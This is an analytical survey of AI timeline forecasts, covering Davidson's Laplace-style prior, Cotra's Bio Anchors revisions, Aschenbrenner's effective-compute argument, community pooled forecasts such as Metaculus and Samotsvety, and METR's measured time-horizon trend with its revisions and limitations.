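Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, tried a different check on the forecast in 2021. He asked what someone who knows almost nothing about how AI works should believe. According to Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021), he considered how long people have been trying to build transformative AI, how many researchers and how much computation they have devoted to it, and that they have not yet succeeded.

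The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession. If an attempt has failed n times and nothing else is known, the rule puts the chance of success on the next try at 1 ÷ (n + 2). Before the first try that is 50%, which would have made human-level AI an even bet in the field's first year. Davidson replaced this with a first-trial probability f chosen by looking at other ambitious research projects:

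chance of success on the next trial = 1 ÷ (n + 1/f)

Suppose that each year since the field began in 1956 counts as one trial at developing AGI, and that the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, Davidson's central value. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364. The cumulative chance from 2020 is about 4% by 2036 and 18% by 2100. Each failure lowers the next year's estimate only slightly, because success was unlikely in any one year.

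Counting trials by calendar year leaves out how much work people do each year, so Davidson also counted them by growth in the number of researchers and in the computation they used. Both were rising fast, which put more trials in the near future. His central estimates of the probability of AGI were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

Karnofsky read Bio Anchors as giving transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Davidson's rule gives nearly the same probability for 2036 but very different ones for the later dates. Most of Cotra's probability for the middle of the century therefore comes from the belief that a lack of computing power is the main thing holding AI back. Davidson's rule cannot test that belief, because its estimate does not depend on how capable GPT-3 is. Karnofsky took the rule's main lesson to be that AI is a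 young field with rapidly growing investment, so an early arrival should not be too surprising. His own estimate was a 50% chance by 2060.

### Cotra's move to 2040

Two years after finishing most of the report, Cotra moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put the probability by 2050 at 60%.

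Ajeya Cotra considered the most important change to be that she now thought transformative AI required less capable models. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research, because AI developers could then speed up the remaining work. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, for example, a tenfold speedup would cut that to about one.

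The lower bar also shortened the training horizon. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and that learning to do this would require very long training episodes. She had seen little progress on that problem, but a coding model can be useful without solving it because there is a vast amount of existing code to learn from and the results of a change are quick to check. She now gave substantial weight to simply scaling up language models, whose horizon is about one subjective second, compared with an average of 32 seconds for her old short-horizon anchor.

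She also found a mistake in her hardware figures. In 2020 a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. At the rates in the worked example, correcting this moves the forecast about two and a half years earlier. Deep learning had also continued to improve with scale, and models had done well on some benchmarks sooner than forecasters predicted. But she was surprised that companies had not found more commercial uses for language models, which suggested a later date.

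One reader of the post thought that automating researchers would help less than Cotra supposed, because experiments on large models need computing power no matter how few people run them. Another calculated that her forecast implied a 3.75% chance of transformative AI arriving in each year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that the details would probably change on reflection, but that some decline made sense because spending could not keep rising so quickly. A third reader had heard from Epoch's Jaime Sevilla that newer data suggested algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, and asked whether she still believed it took 2.5 years.

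Cotra described social pressures on her forecast in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier reasoning look worse, which gave her a motive to revise too little. But most of her friends already believed in short timelines, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early. She has since moved her forecast earlier. In a November 2023 LessWrong dialogue, her median for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was thirteen years away, about 2036.

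### The inputs against the measurements

By 2025 there were five years of data to compare with the report. John Crox used Epoch's measurements to grade Davidson's 2023 successor to Bio Anchors. Davidson's version allowed AI to speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, but it shared many of Cotra's inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) applies Crox's results to the original.

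| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computing, when a billion-dollar training run sounded absurd to many people. They overlooked that companies would also make each run longer. Misjudged algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Growth of 3.6 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 600 over five years, compared with about 140,000 for growth of 10.7 times a year.

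The mistake was in the estimate of algorithmic progress, the part of the model that Cotra had told readers to trust least. She wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her chief source was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a system that nobody had built.

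Alexander explains the error by citing later research, which found that the measured rate of progress varied about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task by 2019. Christiano's chess comparison had already shown the same thing. The threefold annual gain could also change, since it describes recent language models. A forecaster who extends it to 2035 is taking the same kind of risk that Cotra took with image classifiers.

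Some critics noticed the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, and mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms came from a single paper on image classifiers. His main criticism was about Moore's law, which has mattered less. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that progress would be faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the halving times instead of distributions. He was right about the overconfidence, since the published result gave less than a 10% probability to transformative AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

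Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was partly right. No new paradigm had replaced deep learning by early 2026, and effective compute remained a workable measure of progress. The one notable break came in 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation on each answer, but Alexander does not think it was large enough to count as a new paradigm. Yudkowsky was right, however, that the forecast dates were too late. He had argued that either deep learning or its replacement would produce transformative AI sooner.

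When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, it predicted AGI in 2030. Alexander treats this as a partial vindication because the corrected date matches current opinion. But current opinion is also a forecast, and many people who hold it look at the same compute trends. The measurements show that Cotra's growth rates were too low, but they cannot show that 10³² or 10³⁵ FLOP is the right threshold until someone reaches it.

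### Situational Awareness

In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner also used growth in effective compute, but he set no compute threshold for transformative AI. He used AI's recent progress as his benchmark instead. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student, then estimated how much effective compute had grown between the two models.

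Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. Computation in the largest training runs was growing by about half an OOM a year, and better algorithms added about another half. The combined gain was tenfold each year, very close to the 10.7 in Crox's table. He counted 4.5 to 6 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and expected 3 to 6 more in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5.

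Aschenbrenner added a third source of progress, which he called "unhobbling". A chatbot that must answer at once, with no tools and no memory of earlier work, cannot use all the ability it has. With time to reason, access to a computer and a way to carry on with a long project, it becomes more like a remote employee. He did not measure this gain in orders of magnitude with any confidence, but expected it to matter as much as the rest.

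Another jump as large as the last one would take models from the level of a smart high-school student to that of an expert, so he called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 they could do the work of an AI researcher. He expected automated researchers to speed up algorithmic progress enough that superintelligence would follow within a few years. He also thought these advances were unusually likely to come around 2027, because companies could not keep multiplying their spending for long. Cotra had made a similar point about the 2040s.

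The two forecasts can be roughly compared by converting Aschenbrenner's into Cotra's units. Epoch has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Adjusting for a threefold yearly gain in algorithms since 2020 and adding Aschenbrenner's five OOMs gives a few times 10³¹ for 2027. That is slightly below Cotra's short-horizon anchor, to which she gave a weight of at most 20%. Aschenbrenner's forecast in effect assumes that the lower neural-network estimates are right, although his argument for it doesn't mention neurons.

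The comparison with schoolchildren is the weak part of the argument. GPT-4 could pass exams that most adults would fail, but it failed at tasks that children find easy, so its place on a scale of human ages depends on the task. Even if the scale were sound, the next five orders of magnitude might not bring as much improvement as the previous five. Cotra's anchors are speculative, but they are at least meant to estimate how much computation would be enough.

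In June 2025 Nathan Delisle checked the essay's growth rates one by one and found the overall pace roughly supported, with individual models scattered about half an order of magnitude either side of the trend. In March 2026 Jamie Harris reviewed the full range of the essay's claims and found that investment had run ahead of Aschenbrenner's projections but revenue was behind. The highest revenue figure Harris could find was about $60 billion a year, compared with the run rate of about $100 billion sketched in the essay. Harris also noted that models had met the expected benchmarks without producing the shock the essay described.

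A third scorecard, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum two years after the essay, graded eight predictions. It deserves more caution than the other two because its author wrote it with substantial help from an AI model and runs a website that tracks the grades. It marked three predictions as on track: the growth in effective compute, the surge in investment, and models that outperform college graduates at much knowledge work. It marked one as wrong, the claim that open-source models would fade, because the best of them were only three to six months behind the leading proprietary systems. Some readers thought that verdict was too harsh, and the claim has little bearing on when AGI will arrive.

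The scorecard's author graded the prediction that AI would do a researcher's job by 2027 as "open". Models were writing software well by mid-2026, but the author found no demonstration of AI carrying out research from start to finish without people, and eighteen months remained until the end of 2027. It was too early to grade the predictions of an intelligence explosion and superintelligence. Almost all of the essay's good grades so far are for its predictions about inputs. Bio Anchors also did well on spending and chip prices, while its date gradually lost support.

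## Personal judgement and pooled forecasts inside the community

Forecasters who accepted most of Cotra's compute model could still disagree by decades about the date. In November 2023, Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (then at Epoch AI) discussed why they disagreed in *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue moderated by Oliver Habryka of LessWrong. Each gave a median estimate of when AI could replace 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely. Kokotajlo's was four years away, Cotra's thirteen and Erdil's forty.

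### Four, thirteen and forty years

Kokotajlo started from Davidson's extension of Cotra's model but thought training would take a few orders of magnitude less computation. He gave less weight than Cotra did to the comparison with the human brain. He also expected developers to train mostly on short tasks and add long ones at the end. For example, a model might make 100 trillion predictions of the next moment, then train on at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. If each prediction covers about a second, the long tasks at most double the total computation, whereas making all 100 trillion examples a million seconds long would multiply it by a million.

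Cotra agreed with much of this but saw more obstacles. GPT-4 was bad at learning unfamiliar skills from a few examples and behaved erratically on strange inputs, so developers would need bigger models or a lot of tedious engineering. Companies had also taken until 2023 to build the products she had pictured for 2021. She pointed out that doubt about any of these obstacles mostly pushes a four-year forecast later, because it has so little room to move earlier.

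Cotra gave a 25% chance of reaching the milestone within three or four years, while companies could still scale up quickly just by spending more. After that, they would have to wait for new data centres and chip factories. Kokotajlo put the chance at about 50%. Cotra rightly remarked that a gap like this is hard to argue about. Someone would move from 25% to 50% after seeing evidence three times as likely if the milestone will be reached in that period as if it won't, and two people can easily differ by that much without being able to say why.

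Erdil's disagreement was about how far to trust the model. He gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would look back and think it had captured most of what mattered. If it had, he would more or less agree with Cotra. If it hadn't, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a long wait. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives an 80% chance of arrival within forty years, and that the chance is 20% if the model is wrong:

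0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

That is enough to produce a median of forty years without a rival theory of how AI will develop. But the 20% still needs a justification. When Kokotajlo asked why ordinary engineering should take another thirty years after 2030, rather than three or 300, Erdil said he was giving the betting odds he would accept "based on intuition".

Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. Erdil would allow for it by multiplying the wait. Kokotajlo said the law describes people who imagine a series of steps and forget what could go wrong, so it shouldn't apply to someone extending a trend, just as nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for delays. He did apply it to his fastest scenarios. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, so he doubled the wait and got 2027. His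 point about trends is fair, but the trend in computation doesn't show how much computation AGI would need, and that part of his forecast was a judgement.

Kokotajlo then sketched a fast scenario and asked how each stage, if it happened, would change their probability of AGI by 2027.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of it happens | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
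| Late 2024: it becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a larger model plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: millions treat it as a co-worker, and AI researchers' productivity doubles | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: it does nearly all of its developer's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Late 2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

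Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% shows where he disagreed with the others. He assumed that a system able to do nearly all of a laboratory's work must already be AGI. He said he might barely change his mind if it could automate the research and little else. Cotra thought that kind of system was likely, an AI trained so heavily on coding that it could speed up research while remaining worse than people at learning new things. Erdil said he would move substantially towards Cotra's dates if an AI trained on some kinds of video game could learn an unfamiliar kind in about an hour.

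By early 2025 several forecasters had revised their dates, though not all in the same direction. Erdil cut his median estimate from forty years away to thirty. He had pictured laboratories earning around $30 billion a year after a decade, and a commenter calculated that OpenAI was on course to reach that in 2026. Cotra had expected models to take two or three years to master new tests of AI agents, but one to one and a half years now looked likely. She shortened her timeline substantially, even though she still found AI agents useless for booking flights or shopping. Kokotajlo kept his estimate at 2027 in January and, according to the AI Futures Project, moved it to 2028 in February.

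### The olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had been arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. In a 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump made by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. They looked for a disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world, and found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students.

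Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records his and Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasts of how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach gold-medal standard in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

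Christiano also wrote that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. It would also suggest that he had been too sure of what the future looked like. If an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, he would shift his views in the same direction, but by less. A silver or bronze would not change his views. Yudkowsky made no matching list in the comments, but stressed that he had first offered several events he considered likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the end of the world.

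They measured credit in bits, where one bit means that one forecaster gave the actual outcome twice the probability the other did:

gold: log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

no gold: log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ ⅛ bit to Christiano

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42. Bettors on the prediction site Manifold had argued over whether the deadline for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math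 Olympiad* was the contest itself or the end of the year. Christiano wanted the stricter reading, and he confirmed the result when the market resolved as "yes".

Yudkowsky won his bit, but both forecasts scored poorly in absolute terms. Their Brier scores are about 0.71 and 0.85, far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had thought a gold even less likely. Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem did better, since neither company's model solved that year's sixth problem, which was the hardest.

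The result supports earlier dates more clearly than it supports sudden jumps. Christiano had warned that theorem proving was a neglected field with no trend to extend, so a surprise there would reveal little about fields with heavy investment. DeepMind had also reached silver standard in 2024, which makes the gold look like the next step in fairly quick progress. But OpenAI's model was general and didn't rely on methods built for the contest, so it was better evidence about AI as a whole than a specialised theorem prover would have been. After the result, one reader commented that he had lost track of which underlying views had produced the disagreement.

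### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a probability or a date. For each question it publishes a community median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Most of the "Metaculus dates" that people quote come from two of its questions.

The first asks when developers will announce a "weakly general" AI. A single system must:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest;
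- score at least 90% on a hard test of working out what pronouns refer to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The second question is about the "first general AI system" and has much harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio, and average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt and, given suitable robotic hardware, assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

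80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that a system could satisfy the Metaculus definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs or help automate research. Conversely, an AI could do every office job and fail because it couldn't build the required car. Developers who train on much of the internet can also hardly show that they kept to the limit on SAT exams in the training data. The median forecasts therefore depend partly on robotics and on whether anyone runs the tests.

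| When | Median for the "first general AI system" | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | about 50 years |
| Early 2025 | 2031 | about 6 years |
| Early 2026 | November 2033 | nearly 8 years |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | about 6 years |

The 2020 figure comes from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), and the November 2033 date from ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026). TechBullion describes the fall as accelerating, but the median rose by more than two years during 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a similar swing among experts. They favoured short timelines after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024, became sceptical during 2025, and moved back towards short timelines in early 2026. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed the harder question back at October 2032,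 with about 1,900 forecasters, and the weaker one at August 2028, with about 1,800.

Other pooled forecasts are earlier. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects predictions from Metaculus and Manifold, gave a 49% chance of AGI before 2030 and 57% before 2031. That implies a median in early 2030, more than two years before the date Metaculus forecast a month later. Differences in question wording or in who chose to answer could explain the gap.

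### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small, invitation-only team of forecasters, several of whom are superforecasters. Its main founders were Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland. Its published forecasting record is strong, but most of the questions were about geopolitics and technology and resolved within a year. Epoch AI's staff rated the team's AGI forecast the best of the judgement-based forecasts they reviewed.

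Eleven members answered the first survey. As Samotsvety (2022) reported, their pooled probability of AGI was 32% within twenty years and 73% by 2100. The individual answers to the first question ran from 10% to 70%. Lifland removed the highest and lowest answers to each question and took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme probabilities more influence than a simple average does. For forecasts of 10% and 50%, the odds are 1:9 and 1:1:

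√(1/9 × 1) = 1/3, or odds of 1:3, which is 25%

The simple average would be 30%.

Eight members met again on 21 January 2023. According to Samotsvety (2023), their average probabilities were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, and the geometric mean of odds gave almost the same figures. Their individual 50% dates were 2034, 2035, 2037, 2037, 2039, 2039, 2050 and 2060. The average of these dates is 2041, later than the median of 2038 largely because of the two latest forecasts.

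The team's forecast for AGI rose from 32% by late 2042 to 50% by 2041 in about four months, which looks like a larger change than the team suggested when it called its earlier probabilities "a bit lower". Part of the change could come from a new definition of AGI. In 2022 the team defined it as AI that transforms the economy as deeply as a cheap substitute for all human labour would. In 2023 the team defined it as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge, with experts on hand to help. But the members also said they had spent more time with the newest models and now relied less on general rules such as Laplace's.

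The evidence that the team made a new estimate in 2026 is doubtful. TechBullion reports that eight forecasters updated the team's estimate in January 2026, and ABC Money gives the result as a 10% chance by 2026 and 50% by 2041. The January 2023 forecast had the same figures and also came from eight forecasters. The reported update is probably that forecast with the wrong year, so 2041 shouldn't count as evidence of what the team believes now.

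### When averaging helps

The case for pooling is that forecasters make different mistakes, and some of the mistakes cancel out. Suppose AGI arrives in 2050, and four people working separately predict 2038, 2058, 2045 and 2059. Each is wrong by five to twelve years, but their average is exactly 2050.

Now suppose all four have read the same persuasive essay, and it makes each of them predict a date ten years earlier. The forecasts become 2028, 2048, 2035 and 2049, and the average is 2040. Averaging removes their individual errors but not the ten-year error they share. The dates are as spread out as before, so nobody could detect the shared error by checking how much the forecasters disagree.

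More generally, if n forecasters have errors of typical size σ, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

With individual errors of ten years, this gives:

| Forecasters | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 8 | 3.5 years | 8.1 years |
| 1,900 | 0.2 years | 7.7 years |

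If forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the whole Metaculus crowd would provide less information than two independent forecasters. The 0.6 is only an example, because nobody can measure the real correlation for AGI dates until AGI arrives.

The community's forecasts are probably substantially correlated. Most Samotsvety members had read or skimmed Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk and went through it together in weekly meetings. Lifland later helped write AI 2027, so that forecast isn't fully separate from Samotsvety's. Cotra wrote in early 2025 that she now deferred heavily on timelines to a group of engineers at METR and Redwood Research, so averaging her date with theirs counts some of their judgement twice.

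By 2023 Samotsvety's members were discussing whether they had mostly heard arguments from one side. In 2022 Lifland had calculated separate forecasts for the five members who were not heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined. They gave AGI a 26% chance within twenty years, compared with 32% for the whole team, but their estimate for 2100 was slightly higher than the team's. This is mildly reassuring, although the five had been discussing the subject with the rest of the team.

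Lifland gave Metaculus little weight because he guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report. The reading that makes forecasters better informed also gives them the same sources, but their agreement isn't always a sign of shared error, because people who see the same strong evidence ought to move their forecasts in the same direction.

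Adding people from outside the community would improve a pooled forecast only if their errors differed from the community's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress, so an average of the three groups' forecasts would also have been too low.

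## METR's time-horizon trend

Since 2025, the community's forecasters have also had a measured trend to argue from, the growth in METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* recounts that the AI Futures Project called this "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

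### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks that a computer could score automatically:

- 97 tasks, mostly in software, from a collection called HCAST, which take a person between one minute and 30 hours;
- 7 machine-learning research problems from a collection called RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours;
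- 66 single steps of a programmer's work, which take between one and 30 seconds.

One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty.

METR then paid people to attempt the tasks and timed them. Most had attended leading universities, and they averaged about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. METR had no human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so it estimated their lengths.

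Each model attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers counted a run as a success if it reached a threshold based on human performance. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The fit determines h and β. When a task's length t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% horizon. β determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms and a β of 1, the odds of success are h to t. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have a 20% chance of success on a 64-hour task and an 80% chance on a four-hour task (odds of 16 to 4), which makes its 80% horizon four hours.

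The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

### The values and their revisions

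Kwa and colleagues first published their paper in March 2025, and a later version includes OpenAI's o3, released that April. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

The researchers also read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of its 31 runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early.

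In January 2026 METR revised the suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how the researchers added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, which brought the total to 228. They measured 14 models again. These are some of the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
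| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The older models moved down and the newer ones up, so the recent part of the line became steeper. The doubling time in days depends on where the fit starts:

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
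| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the new figure for the whole period combines old values for those models with new values for the rest. The researchers suspect that the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. This is a weakness in the trend, because part of the apparent acceleration between the two suites came from changing the test.

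On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that restrains the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January values for those models are somewhat high. At 89 days per doubling, a 20% shorter horizon delays the projected date of any later milestone by only about a month.

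METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50% time horizon at "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report in The Decoder, gives the confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added the model to its web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May, and it was still the latest addition in August.

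The result fits the faster doubling times better. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a time horizon of 320 minutes. From there, the frontier would have reached 16 hours around October 2026 if the horizon doubled every 196 days, and in April if it doubled every 89 days. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend had implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that forecasts made a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

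### From 16 hours to a working month

Forecasters often extend the trend to a working month, 167 hours. From 16 hours that takes:

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

Ramez Naam, a critic of the trend, reads Mythos Preview's 80% horizon from METR's chart as four hours, which leaves about 5.4 doublings. Counting from March 2026, the dates are:

| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches a month | 80% horizon reaches a month |
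|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | February 2029 |

The starting point is uncertain too. Sixteen hours was a lower bound at the edge of what the suite could measure. Across the confidence interval for the starting point, the 50% date ranges from August 2026 to April 2027 if the time horizon doubles every 89 days, and from January 2027 to July 2028 if it doubles every 196 days.

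Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated that AI would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The dates moved earlier mainly because the horizon grew faster after 2024 than it had since 2019. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Companies could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly because it started from a small base. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing budgets.

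### Too few long tasks

METR's 2026 revision included only 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, up from 14, and METR had human times for only five of them. Of the 228 tasks in the suite, five take a person 16 hours or more. Once a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, METR has little data for estimating the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as "nearly saturated", and METR now warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable.

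The extra tasks lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The errors also affect the doubling time less than they affect any one model's horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, for example, every model's horizon will be too long, but the slope of the line will hardly change.

The human times also contain errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, noted that METR averages only the successful attempts and treats the result as exact. In the 2025 data, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is probably harder than the successful times indicate. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a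 factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. That would have made the recorded times for those tasks too short and changed the slope of the trend, so that recent models appeared to have made less progress than they had.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. In a statistical fit to 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks became steadily harder. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

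Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 may come from models crossing this flat stretch, but that can't explain all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the stretch in February 2025, with a time horizon of 60 minutes. By March 2026, time horizons had reached 16 hours, which is four doublings in about thirteen months, or roughly one every 99 days. This rate is calculated from two uncertain points, so it is weaker evidence than a fitted line.

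### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success, and real projects often lack both. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This offers only limited reassurance about the trend, since even the messier tasks had to be tidy enough to score.

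Time horizons grew faster on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source programs, doubling around every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The researchers suspected that the benchmark's time estimates were too low for its easier tasks, which would exaggerate the growth. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other areas, including self-driving and computer use. Growth was again roughly exponential, but the horizons differed widely between domains.

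The people METR timed were also new to each task, as a contractor would be on the first day. In a small test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. Model performance matched predictions based on the contractors' times but fell short of those based on the maintainers' times. An experienced employee might therefore finish a "16-hour" task in one to three hours.

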